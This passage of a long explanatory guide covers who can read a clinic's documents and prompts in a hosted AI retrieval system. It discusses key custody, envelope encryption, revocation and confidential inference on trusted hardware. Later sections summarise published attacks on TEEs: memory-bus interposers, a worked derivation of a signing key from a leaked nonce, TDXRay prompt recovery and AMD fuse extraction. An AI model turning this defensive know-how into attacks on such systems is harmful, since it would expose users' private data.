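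Who reads the log matters as much as how often. The provider's staff usually read it, so an insider's own colleagues do the monitoring. An administrator with enough power can also edit a log on a machine they control, so careful companies send copies to a system that those administrators can't change. Customers are sometimes better at spotting misuse, because they know what normal use looks like. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its email in Microsoft's cloud. The intruders, whom Microsoft linked to China, had obtained one of the company's signing keys and forged credentials that the mail service accepted. The department spotted them in a detailed record of mailbox reads that came only with a more expensive subscription. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the department, and afterwards made more of its logs available without extra charge.

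The controls are worth asking for, but they don't remove the risk from authorised decryption. They work well against a curious employee and fairly well against a single corrupt engineer. They are weak against bribed staff whose job is to open records and against an intruder acting with the service's own permissions, and they do nothing to stop a company from complying with a court order.

### The insiders' rows

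The clinic's grid has separate rows for insiders at the inference provider and at the database host. The entries below describe an insider who can act as the service, with standard encryption switched on:

| Adversary | Documents | Questions | Answers | Access patterns | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insider at the inference provider** | **Passages in the prompts that pass during the access, and in any stored logs or batch files** | **The same** | **The same** | **Which passages went with each question, for those prompts** | **Can use the provider's keys to its logs and files** |
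| **Insider at the database host** | **All text and embeddings, in one copy** | **Embeddings only** | **None** | **Rows retrieved during the access, and earlier ones if the host logs them** | **Can use the disk key without seeing it** |

If an inference provider honours zero data retention (ZDR), an insider there with access for one afternoon gets perhaps 250 questions with their passages and answers. An insider at the database host can copy the whole collection in the same afternoon.

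Role limits give insiders with lesser roles less access. A billing clerk at either company might see only the clinic's name and how much it uses the service. The clinic should therefore ask each provider how many people and programs can act as the service, as well as how many employees have "access to customer data", since that phrase may leave out the programs.

The Fireworks case also calls for a row that the grid doesn't have yet. The attackers came in through a company that merely hosted some of the provider's development machines, and which most of Fireworks' customers had probably never heard of. An insider there can get whatever those machines can reach:

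| Adversary | Documents | Questions | Answers | Access patterns | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insider at a company that hosts a provider's machines** | **Whatever the hosted machines can read** | **The same** | **The same** | **The same** | **Any credential stored on those machines or in their memory** |

The clinic can't fill in this row alone, because the entries depend on which machines the provider rents and what it lets them do. The clinic can ask whether the provider's development machines can read production data. They shouldn't be able to read the clinic's letters.

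## Who holds the keys

An insider at the database host can use the disk key without seeing it. Most cloud keys are kept in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request but don't release it. Who can read the clinic's letters therefore depends more on who can get the device to use the key than on who has a copy of it.

### Envelope encryption

Cloud services rarely encrypt data directly with the key in the HSM. They use two layers, an arrangement known as envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the record, and a master key encrypts the data key. A key service keeps the master key in its HSMs. When the database host stores a passage:

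1. The host asks the key service for a data key.
2. The key service generates one at random and returns it in two forms, one in plaintext and one encrypted ("wrapped") with the master key.
3. The host encrypts the passage with the plaintext data key and erases that key from its memory.
4. The host stores the encrypted passage and the wrapped key side by side.

When a question retrieves the passage:

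1. The host sends the wrapped key to the key service.
2. The key service checks that the host has permission, unwraps the key inside an HSM and returns the plaintext data key.
3. The host decrypts the passage in its own memory.

For a passage p, a data key d and a master key m, the host stores

c = Encrypt(d, p) and w = Encrypt(m, d)

A toy cipher that adds the key to each digit and drops any tens shows the steps. Data key 3 turns the passage 741 into 074, and master key 5 turns the data key into 8. To read the passage, the host sends 8 to the key service, gets back 3, and uses it to turn 074 back into 741. If the customer changes the master key to 9, the key service unwraps the 8 and wraps the 3 again as 2, and the stored 074 does not change.

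Changing a master key therefore takes little work. If each of the clinic's 80,000 passages had its own 32-byte data key, the host would have to replace about 2.6 MB of wrapped keys instead of re-encrypting 592 MB of data. Some services add more layers. Pinecone, a hosted vector database, gives every project, index and namespace (a subdivision of an index) its own key, each wrapped with the one above. Every file also has its own data key. As AWS points out, the top key always has to remain in plaintext, so it belongs in an HSM.

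The most important step for privacy is when the key service returns the plaintext data key to the host. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that data keys, unlike master keys, are for use outside the key service. Once the host has a data key, the key service can't monitor what the host decrypts with it or take the key back.

### A test for custody

The test of key custody is who can trigger a decryption, whose consent they need, and what record it leaves. In the clinic's present database, the host's server can trigger one at any time without anyone at the clinic agreeing to it. If the host keeps a record, only the host can see it.

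In a case that became public in January 2026, Microsoft was able to give the FBI the recovery keys for three encrypted laptops because it held copies of them. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, is on by default in many modern PCs, and Microsoft encourages users to store a recovery key in their Microsoft account in case they lock themselves out. QOSHE's *Microsoft Gave FBI Keys To Unlock Encrypted Data, Exposing Major Privacy Flaw* (2026), a repost of the original Forbes report, describes the warrant for the keys, which the FBI served on Microsoft in early 2025 while investigating an alleged fraud against Guam's Covid unemployment programme. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) also reported that Microsoft provided the keys, in *Microsoft gave FBI a set of BitLocker encryption keys*.

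The encryption seems to have been sound. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement admitted that the agency had no tools to break into BitLocker devices. The FBI could read the laptops because Microsoft held their recovery keys and could share them without the owners' consent. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft quietly gave FBI access to BitLocker encryption keys*, Microsoft gets about 20 such requests a year and often can't help, because the user never uploaded the key.

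### Keys the provider manages

By default, cloud services usually manage the keys themselves. AWS calls these "AWS owned keys" and charges nothing for them. The customer can't see who may use such a key or when the service has used it, and can't delete it. The service can therefore decrypt the data without the customer's knowledge or consent. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* also describes provider-managed keys as the default.

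AWS provides no way to export a master key in plaintext, and several AWS employees have to act together to administer the HSMs. These restrictions make the master key very hard to steal. But an insider at the database service doesn't need to steal it, because the service gets data keys by requesting them.

### Keys the customer manages in a cloud key service

A customer-managed key is a master key that the customer creates in its own account at a cloud key service, and the customer decides who may use it. Pinecone's *Configure customer-managed encryption keys* describes how the customer creates a key and a role in its own AWS account. The role is a set of permissions that Pinecone's servers can take on. Once the clinic set up the role, Pinecone's servers could decrypt its data without further approval until the clinic withdrew the permission.

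AWS would also log every use of the key in the clinic's account. But the log would show only that Pinecone unwrapped a key, not which letters it then read. Suppose Pinecone unwraps a key that opens the whole index, and unwraps it again every 15 minutes, the longest it keeps anything in its memory caches. The log would show 32 entries for an eight-hour day, even if an intruder on Pinecone's servers had copied all 80,000 passages.

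Companies that host models also offer customer-managed keys for the data they store. OpenAI generates the data keys, and the customer's cloud key service holds the master key that encrypts them. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar feature, but the key protects only data written after it takes effect, and the customer can never remove or replace it. A workspace with such a key must also retain data, so the clinic apparently can't combine its own key with zero data retention. Zero data retention would probably protect the clinic better, because Anthropic wouldn't store its prompts.

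According to an earlier version of the Anthropic page, from June 2026, the customer's key did not protect caches or data that Anthropic keeps for less than 24 hours. Anthropic also didn't support the feature for organisations that had switched on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. An American clinic would have to check whether that has changed.

For customers who keep their keys in Microsoft's cloud, the June page specifies an RSA key. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December may affect RSA, so someone who stores the wrapped data keys now might be able to unwrap them later. Pinecone's instructions specify a symmetric key, which is safer when customers can choose.

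Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a second log, which records when Anthropic's reviewers look at a customer's prompts or answers. It doesn't record automated processing, such as running the model or scanning for abuse. An intruder who ran a program under the service's identity would presumably leave no entry in this log.

### Keys the customer imports

A customer can also generate a master key on its own equipment and send a copy to the cloud. At AWS, an HSM decrypts the copy, encrypts it again and stores it. Custody is then the same as for a customer-managed key that AWS generated, because the same services can have data decrypted under the same permissions, and the same log records the decryptions.

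The customer gains some control over the key because it knows how its equipment produced the key, and it can delete the key material from AWS and import it again later. However, the customer's own copy is a limited backup because AWS ties every ciphertext to one particular master-key entry. If the customer deletes that entry, it can't decrypt the data with a new one made from the same material.

Vendors often call this arrangement "bring your own key", but they use the phrase loosely. OpenAI applies it to any master key in the customer's own cloud account, including one that the cloud provider generated. Customers should therefore ask the custody questions whatever the arrangement is called.

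### Keys in a service the customer runs

AWS's *External key stores* describes a way to keep the master key out of the cloud. The key stays in a device or program that the customer runs, and AWS reaches it through a proxy, a program that the customer also runs. To decrypt a data key, AWS sends the encrypted key to the proxy, which can reject the request.

AWS wraps each data key with its own key, and the customer then wraps the result with a key of its own. In the toy cipher, AWS uses its key 5 to turn the data key 3 into 8, and the customer uses its key 6 to turn the 8 into 4. Neither can recover the 3 without the other. This double wrapping protects the data key on its way to the proxy, but it means that the customer can't decrypt anything outside AWS, even with its own key.

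Under the custody test, the cloud service can still cause a decryption, but the customer can now approve or refuse each unwrapping and keeps its own record. AWS includes the caller's identity and the key's name in each request. The clinic could refuse unfamiliar callers, or refuse all requests while it is closed, which is 128 hours a week if it opens for 40. A request from an intruder acting as the database service during opening hours would look like any other.

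Running its own key server would also expose the clinic to more downtime. If the key server works 99% of the time and the cloud 99.9%, both work at once about 98.9% of the time. Searches would be unavailable for about four days a year, compared with about nine hours for the cloud alone, though cached data keys would cover short interruptions. AWS warns that for most customers the added risks to availability and speed will exceed the perceived security benefits.

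The clinic may not have this option, because Pinecone instructs customers to choose a key that AWS generates, which excludes imported and external keys.

### Encryption before upload

In the last arrangement, the clinic's application encrypts each passage on the clinic's own server and uploads only ciphertext. Libraries such as AWS's Database Encryption SDK, which uses envelope encryption for individual records, can do this. Only the clinic can cause a decryption, so the host never needs to ask for the clinic's consent. The clinic records decryptions in its own log.

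This works for the stored passages but not for the prompts, which the model has to read.

The table shows who can get the plaintext of the clinic's passages from the database under each arrangement. "Only after revocation" means that a party can get the plaintext until the customer has withdrawn the key and the service has discarded its cached copies.

| Adversary | Provider-managed | Customer-managed | Imported | Customer's external service | Encrypted before upload |
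|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a disk or an encrypted backup | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Insider or intruder on the running database server | Not stopped | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Stopped |
| Court order served on the host | Not stopped | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Stopped |
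| Stranger with the clinic's database password | Not stopped | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Only after revocation | Stopped |
| Cloud company that runs both the disks and the key service | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Only after revocation | Stopped, unless it also holds the clinic's master key |
| Intruder on the clinic's own server | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

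The cloud company's row applies if the company is willing to override its own permission system or if a court compels it to. A customer who distrusts the company that much gains little from managing a key inside its cloud.

### What an enabled key allows

The middle columns of the table are alike because a service has to decrypt data to search or show it. Pinecone separates the servers that store data, which hold only ciphertext, from the servers that answer queries, which handle the data unencrypted. This protects against a thief who copies the storage but not against someone with access to the query servers, whoever manages the key. A customer who manages the key can end the service's access to the data and have a record of that access, but while the key is enabled the service still decrypts data into its own memory.

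Revoking a key doesn't take effect immediately, because services keep data keys to avoid requesting them every time. Pinecone says data stays readable for up to 15 minutes after a customer withdraws the key, and Anthropic says it loses the ability to decrypt within about an hour. In 15 minutes, an intruder could copy the clinic's whole collection 18 times.

For a virtual disk, the delay between disabling a key and losing access to the data can have no limit. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that when a server attaches an encrypted disk, the underlying hardware obtains the data key and keeps it for as long as the disk stays attached. Disabling the master key therefore has no immediate effect. The disk becomes unreadable only after someone detaches it and tries to attach it again, and a busy database server might run for months before that happens. The clinic should ask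 its host how long data stays readable after revocation, and whether a server has to restart before revocation takes effect.

The customer also has to know that something is wrong before revoking a key. Notion cut off Fireworks by the morning after the first warning, about ten days after the attackers got in. Revoking a key that day would have protected any data the attackers had not yet copied and any that remained in encrypted backups.

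Customers sometimes confuse revoking a key with rotating it. Rotation replaces the material inside a master key, and the key service keeps the old material so that it can still read old data. If a service is switched to a different master key, the new key can't unwrap what the old one wrapped. OpenAI treats such a switch as a revocation and warns that older data will remain inaccessible. An administrator who switches keys as routine maintenance could therefore lock an organisation out of its own files. Rotation also won't lock out an intruder, because a service that has permission to use the key keeps that permission.

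### Deleting data by destroying the key

A host may hold the clinic's letters on several servers and in months of backups, and the clinic can't check that the host has erased every copy. If decrypting any copy requires the same master key, the clinic can destroy that key to make them all unreadable, which engineers call crypto-shredding. According to Cockroach Labs' *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK) Overview*, neither the customer nor the host can recover a database after the key is gone, even from the host's own backups.

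AWS makes the customer wait between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a master key, to protect against mistakes. During that time, nobody can use the key for new requests, and the customer can still cancel the deletion.

Destroying a key does not erase data that has already been decrypted. Copies may survive in a log, in a support engineer's export, or in the hands of an intruder. Other copies may be stored without the protection of the customer's key by design. Anthropic can preserve certain content this way, and records an event in the customer's log when it does.

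If one master key protects the whole collection, destroying it makes every record unreadable, so a clinic can't use this method to erase a single patient's records. turbopuffer's *Encryption with Customer Managed Keys (CMEK)* describes a vector database that accepts a different key for each namespace. A company that sells software to many clinics could give each clinic a namespace and let it hold its own key. To be able to erase one patient's records, a clinic could encrypt them before upload, using a separate master key for each patient. If patients shared a master key, deleting one patient's wrapped data keys would not be enough, because the shared key could still unwrap the copies in the host's backups.

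### Losing the key

Destroying a key makes the data unrecoverable, even if it happens by accident. If a customer loses an external key, AWS can't recover the data. Anthropic can't recover data under a deleted customer key either, and Pinecone doesn't offer backups for projects that use a customer key. Pinecone and Anthropic don't let customers change a key once it is in place, and Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes the same restriction for Google's AI Applications. The clinic would have to get the choice right before it uploads anything.

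Extra copies of a key protect against loss but give thieves more places to look. A threshold scheme avoids some of this trade-off by splitting the key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. The clinic draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives the point (1, 11) to its manager, (2, 15) to a doctor and (3, 19) to its lawyer. Any two of them can draw the line again and read off its value at x = 0, which is 7. (Real schemes use arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing.)

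Suppose a key is split among three people so that any two shares can rebuild it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single copy. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being robbed, the chance that thieves get the key is also about 0.7%, compared with 14% if all three people had full copies.

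If the clinic lost the key to the hosted passages, it would only have to encrypt them again with a new key and upload them, provided that it still had the original letters in its own records. Losing the key is a much greater risk for an organisation whose only copy is in the cloud.

### A key that decrypts nothing

A signing key can give access to plaintext without decrypting anything. The intruders whom the US State Department caught reading its email in 2023 had one. When a user logs in to Microsoft's cloud, an identity system issues a token stating who the user is and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can forge a valid token for another user, and the mail service will then decrypt and send that user's messages.

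The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key from 2016 to break into mailboxes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail service checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any account on the service worldwide. The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

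Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff changed the consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped changing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm for old keys. It investigated 46 theories of how the group had got the key, and in September 2023 named a leaked crash report as the most probable source. It later found no evidence for this, but did not correct its public account until March 2024. When the board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been stolen.

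Disk encryption was irrelevant because the intruders never needed to access a disk. A customer-managed key for the mailboxes would not have stopped them either, since the mail service would have used it to answer the forged requests. Under the custody test, whoever had the 2016 key could cause a decryption without anyone else's consent, leaving a record much like that of ordinary reading.

An inventory of the clinic's keys should therefore include everything that can make a service decrypt its data: the access key for its database, the password of its cloud account administrator, who could grant a stranger use of the master key, and the signing keys that its providers use to check logins. The clinic doesn't control the signing keys and will probably never learn how old they are.

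### The clinic encrypts its own passages

The clinic could encrypt text before upload without changing its host. HashiCorp's *Solving the data security challenge for AI builders* demonstrates this with Pinecone and HashiCorp's own key service, Vault. The application encrypts text before storing it and decrypts it after retrieval, just before passing it to the language model. For the clinic, each row in the database would hold an embedding, an encrypted passage and a wrapped data key. For each question, the application would unwrap eight keys and decrypt about 10 KB of text, too little work for the doctor to notice.

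The worst place for the clinic's master key would be a file on the application server, because a thief who broke into that server would find the database password there too. A separate key service is better, and it should not belong to the company whose disks hold the ciphertext. If the database host rents its machines from AWS and the clinic also keeps its master key at AWS, then AWS holds both the ciphertext and the key, and one court order could reach them.

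The number of data keys also matters. If one data key covered the whole collection, the application would unwrap it every morning, and an intruder on the server could then decrypt everything with only that one unwrapping logged. If each passage had its own key, the key service would log up to 4,000 unwrappings a day from the staff's work and could refuse any beyond, say, 6,000. An intruder who avoided disrupting that work could take 2,000 passages a day and would need 40 days for the whole collection, or less if they also collected passages decrypted for the staff's questions.

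This design prevents anyone who gets in through the host from reading the text. An administrator logged in to the database server sees only ciphertext, as does a stranger who finds the clinic's database password. A court order served on the host would also produce only ciphertext, so the authorities would have to go to the clinic or its key service to get the readable text.

The clinic would have to run keyword search, which is useful for exact terms such as drug names, on its own server instead of at the host. It would also have to protect any columns it keeps for filtering, such as a patient's name or date of birth, or the host could still tell whose letter it is storing.

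The switch would not protect the 80,000 passages the host has already stored in plaintext. The host's backups may contain them for months, even after the clinic overwrites the rows. The clinic should ask how long the host keeps backups and treat the text as exposed until the last one expires. If the clinic had used a customer-managed key from the beginning, it could have moved to a new database and destroyed the old key, making the old backups unreadable.

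Even after the backups expire, the host still has readable embeddings, from which attackers can often rebuild some of the text. It also sees which rows each question retrieves. The clinic's key doesn't hide the text from the embedding service or the inference provider, because both need it unencrypted.

The clinic's own server gains the most power because it can now cause every decryption. It therefore matters more than before who can log in to it and what staff do with copies of keys. The blogger arinyaho, in *RAG Security (4)*, observes that problems often begin when somebody copies a key, for instance into a test environment, or lets it slip into a log. A supplier who asks the clinic for "a copy of the production settings" to track down a fault may be asking for access to every letter.

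## Trusted hardware that keeps the operator out

Encrypting the passages before upload hides their text from the database host, but the inference provider still reads eight of them with every question. Confidential inference is meant to prevent that without changing how the model computes. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which should keep the machine's operator from reading its memory. The clinic's application sends a prompt only after checking which software will receive it.

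### A question to a sealed machine

On a server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. Cloud companies run many of them on one physical server under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor can't read it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU and the main processor encrypt everything they send each other.

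Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how this works in Model Vault Encrypted, its sealed hosting service. The clinic would run a small Cohere program, called a proxy, on its own server. A question would then go through these steps:

1. As the confidential machine starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the model-serving software. This is called measurement.
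2. The software inside the machine generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprints and the public key. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its own.
4. The clinic's proxy checks that the evidence comes from genuine chips, that debugging is off, that the GPU is in confidential mode and that the fingerprints match an approved list. If any check fails, it refuses to connect.
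5. The proxy encrypts the prompt with a fresh session key that only the holder of the secret key can recover, and sends it.
6. The confidential machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation. The provider's load balancer, where an ordinary encrypted connection ends, now handles only ciphertext.

A toy calculation shows how one fingerprint can cover several layers of software. It starts with 0 and, for each layer, multiplies the running value by 7, adds the layer's number and keeps the last two digits. Firmware numbered 12, an operating system numbered 30 and a model server numbered 45 give 12, then 14, then 43. If the provider swaps in operating system 31, which copies prompts, the values become 12, 15 and 50. The proxy accepts only 43, so it rejects the result. A dishonest provider could easily find other software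 that also produces 43 here, but real hash functions make that infeasible.

The signed report must contain the public key. Otherwise a dishonest host could forward a genuine report from a sealed machine, attach its own public key and read whatever the clinic sent. The host could also reuse an old report, so on AMD machines the proxy sends a new random number each time and checks that the report contains it.

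The same method can protect the model's owner. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the model's maker distributes it in encrypted form, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to software with valid attestation. A company that wants to run its model on rented machines therefore has its own reason to use this hardware.

### Three services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It set five requirements for the service: servers must keep nothing from a request after answering it, technical means must enforce the promises, engineers must have no privileged access even during an outage, nobody must be able to attack one chosen user without attacking the whole system, and researchers must be able to verify which software is running. The service originally ran only on servers with Apple's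 own chips.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, and introduced the protections there gradually during a summer preview. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a public-style ledger of every Google machine in the fleet and can add entries but not change existing ones. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software evidence relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. InfoQ (2026) notes that the service on Apple's own chips continues, and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in 2026.

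Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for phone features on Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google says the system's security properties are "comparable to a typical TEE" and that administrators cannot access running workloads. Third-party relays hide users' network addresses, and anonymous tokens separate the login from the request.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, but they did not assess the AMD SEV-SNP platform that part of the system relies on, or the phone apps that use the service (NCC Group, 2025). They found that timing differences in a relay could unmask users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users adds noise.

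Cohere's is the only one of the three services that the clinic could buy for its letters. Cohere also publishes the clearest account of what its design leaves out.

| Service | What it is meant to stop | What it leaves open | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Privileged staff at either company, tampering in the supply chain, side channels from the host | Protections incomplete during the 2026 preview | All published binaries; live servers in a research mode |
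| Google | Access by administrators, physical extraction of data | Possible unmasking of users through relay timing | NCC Group's report; the open-source code for encrypted sessions |
| Cohere | A malicious host or hypervisor, insiders at Cohere or the cloud company, network attackers, substituted software | Side channels, deep physical access, message sizes and timing, the operator switching the service off | Source code, rebuilt binaries, signed lists of approved fingerprints, fresh hardware evidence |

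### The cost in speed

The encryption barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Moving data between the main processor and the GPU is slower, and serving software makes many small transfers for every token. If the GPU computes for g milliseconds in each step and the protected transfers add h, the slowdown is

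h / g

With h = 1, each step takes 1 millisecond longer, which is 33% of a 3-millisecond step and 2% of a 50-millisecond step. Servers that process many requests together have longer steps, so this overhead slows them proportionally less.

The measured slowdown varies with the software configuration and the workload. On NVIDIA's older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4 to 8% loss of throughput, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Yin and Wang found a loss of 13 to 27% on two newer GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3% on the B200 with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with standard settings. Tinfoil (2026) found the widest range, with the wait between tokens growing by about 1% with suitable software and by more than 100% when few requests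 ran at once. All of these results except Chrapek and Copik's come from people who work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, although a vendor has little reason to exaggerate a slowdown.

In the worst case, a doctor at the clinic waits eight or nine seconds for an answer that used to take four. This is fairly likely, because each Cohere vault runs on machines that serve only one customer, so the clinic's questions would rarely overlap. The idle time might matter more than the slowdown. At eight seconds each, 500 answers a day keep the server busy for about 67 minutes, less than 5% of the time, and a clinic that rented the machine by the hour would also pay for the time it sat idle.

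### Reading the memory from outside the chip

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that bypass the protection by physically tapping the memory. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. The attacks work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version covers up to 1 TB.

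Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, manipulates electrical signals so that one memory address secretly leads to another, which lets an attacker reach memory that the processor should protect. WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observe the signals.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Reading and writing protected memory on Intel; planting a backdoor in a confidential machine on AMD |
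| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The attestation key of Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in current servers | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; other signing keys from a confidential machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 chips |

The most damaging prize is an attestation key. When the processor signs a report, it draws a secret random number k and works through it a few bits at a time, loading one entry of a small table for each group of bits. The attackers first record the ciphertext of every table entry. They then watch which ciphertexts the processor loads, and so learn k. The signature satisfies

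s = (z + r·d) / k

where d is the secret signing key and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number n. The attacker can work out s, z and r from the signed report. Rearranging gives

d = (s·k − z) / r

With toy values n = 23, s = 20, k = 5, z = 10 and r = 3, the signing key d is (20 × 5 − 10) / 3 mod 23 = 30 mod 23 = 7. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the earlier WireTap extraction took under 45 minutes.

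Anyone who has the private signing key d can sign reports about machines that have no protection. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work outside any TEE and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting evidence from someone else's GPU as their own. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, their forged TDX report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A careful client would reject them, but the forger could just as easily copy the approved fingerprints.

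### When the adversary owns the building

The chip makers replied that such attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to issue a vulnerability number because its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity against someone with physical access. It recommended an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack is also out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD planned no mitigations. Arm, the other large designer of such hardware, took the same position on Battering RAM, The Hacker News (2025) reports.

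There is a fair case for leaving physical attacks out of the threat model. Protecting a terabyte of memory against replayed and altered data adds a lot of overhead, and large cloud companies already guard their data centers. Far fewer people can touch a server than can log in to it. The intruders at Fireworks, for example, worked over the network, which doesn't give an attacker the physical access needed to install a circuit board.

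However, TEE.fail weakens the argument, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the machine that serves the clinic. They can buy a genuine server, extract its key at home, and use the key to pass off an unprotected machine elsewhere as a protected one. They must still divert the clinic's connection, which they could do if they controlled the provider's load balancer. To prevent this, the client has to check the identity of the machine as well as its type. Intel points out that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved processors or proof of location. An attacker would then need physical access to one of the listed servers.

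None of this helps if the adversary owns the listed servers. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. Audits deter a company that fears exposure, but they can't do much about an undetectable attack. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Intel's stated aims. Writing for Intel in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Valamehr (2026) says that TDX should protect workloads even against "malicious insiders", which would include a technician who tampers with the hardware.

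The exclusion is a reasonable statement of what the chips can do, but it doesn't justify telling a customer that the building's owner cannot read the data, so it matters who the owner is. If Cohere rents its machines from a cloud company, Cohere's staff can't install an interposer, and the clinic is trusting only the cloud company not to install one. Google owns the buildings, chips and software of Private AI Compute, so NCC Group concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposure unless the organisation as a whole decided otherwise.

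### Attacks that need no screwdriver

The 2026 attacks are in some ways more worrying, because a malicious operator can carry them out from a keyboard.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from Intel TDX machines without decrypting any memory. The leak comes from the tokenizer, the program that looks up each token's number in the model's vocabulary. It keeps the vocabulary in numbered lists, and a public formula determines which list holds which word. For example, "Hello" is in list 2,813, after "PAINT". If the tokenizer accesses the memory holding "PAINT", then the memory holding "Hello", and stops, the word was "Hello".

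The hypervisor can track these steps because it still manages the machine's memory. It blocks access to a set of memory pages, and the hardware reports which page the confidential machine tried to use. Timing measurements on the processor's cache then narrow the location to 64 bytes. The attacker has to send test prompts for about six hours to find the table, but the result stays valid until the program restarts.

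The researchers tested 500 one-sentence questions, observing each once. They recovered 287 exactly from a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 and 316 from one for Gemma 3. From invented personal profiles, they recovered 90.8% and 99.8% of the Social Security numbers, respectively. Reading the questions took at most about a third of a second on average, so a user would hardly notice. Encrypting the GPU doesn't help because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor.

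The tests favoured the attacker because they ran small models on one processor core with no other users. A busy server would presumably be noisier. But the clinic's prompts are full of names and drug names, and an attacker doesn't need to recover every word.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replied that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance. Hornetz and colleagues tried one such fix, a table whose lookups all look alike from outside. Each lookup became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds. At ten microseconds per token, a 2,500-token prompt would take an extra 25 milliseconds. *OTRO* (2026) applies the same idea using oblivious RAM, the technique that Compass uses to hide which records a client reads. The TDXRay team notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Attestation alone doesn't show whether a provider's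 tokenizer now hides its lookups, so a customer should ask the provider.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan generation using only software. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version by hashing this secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Because the hash can't be reversed, someone who steals an old version's key can't compute a newer one, but the root secret is enough to compute the keys for every version.

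The secret consists of 256 fuses, tiny switches that can be burned from 0 to 1 but never changed back. AMD prevented software from reading the fuses, but not from burning them. Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They could then burn one fuse, restart the machine and check whether the attestation key had changed, which it would only if the bit had been 0. At five minutes a restart, all 256 bits would take less than a day. Burning every fuse ruins the chip's own identity, but the attacker keeps a copy of it and can sign reports for any firmware version.

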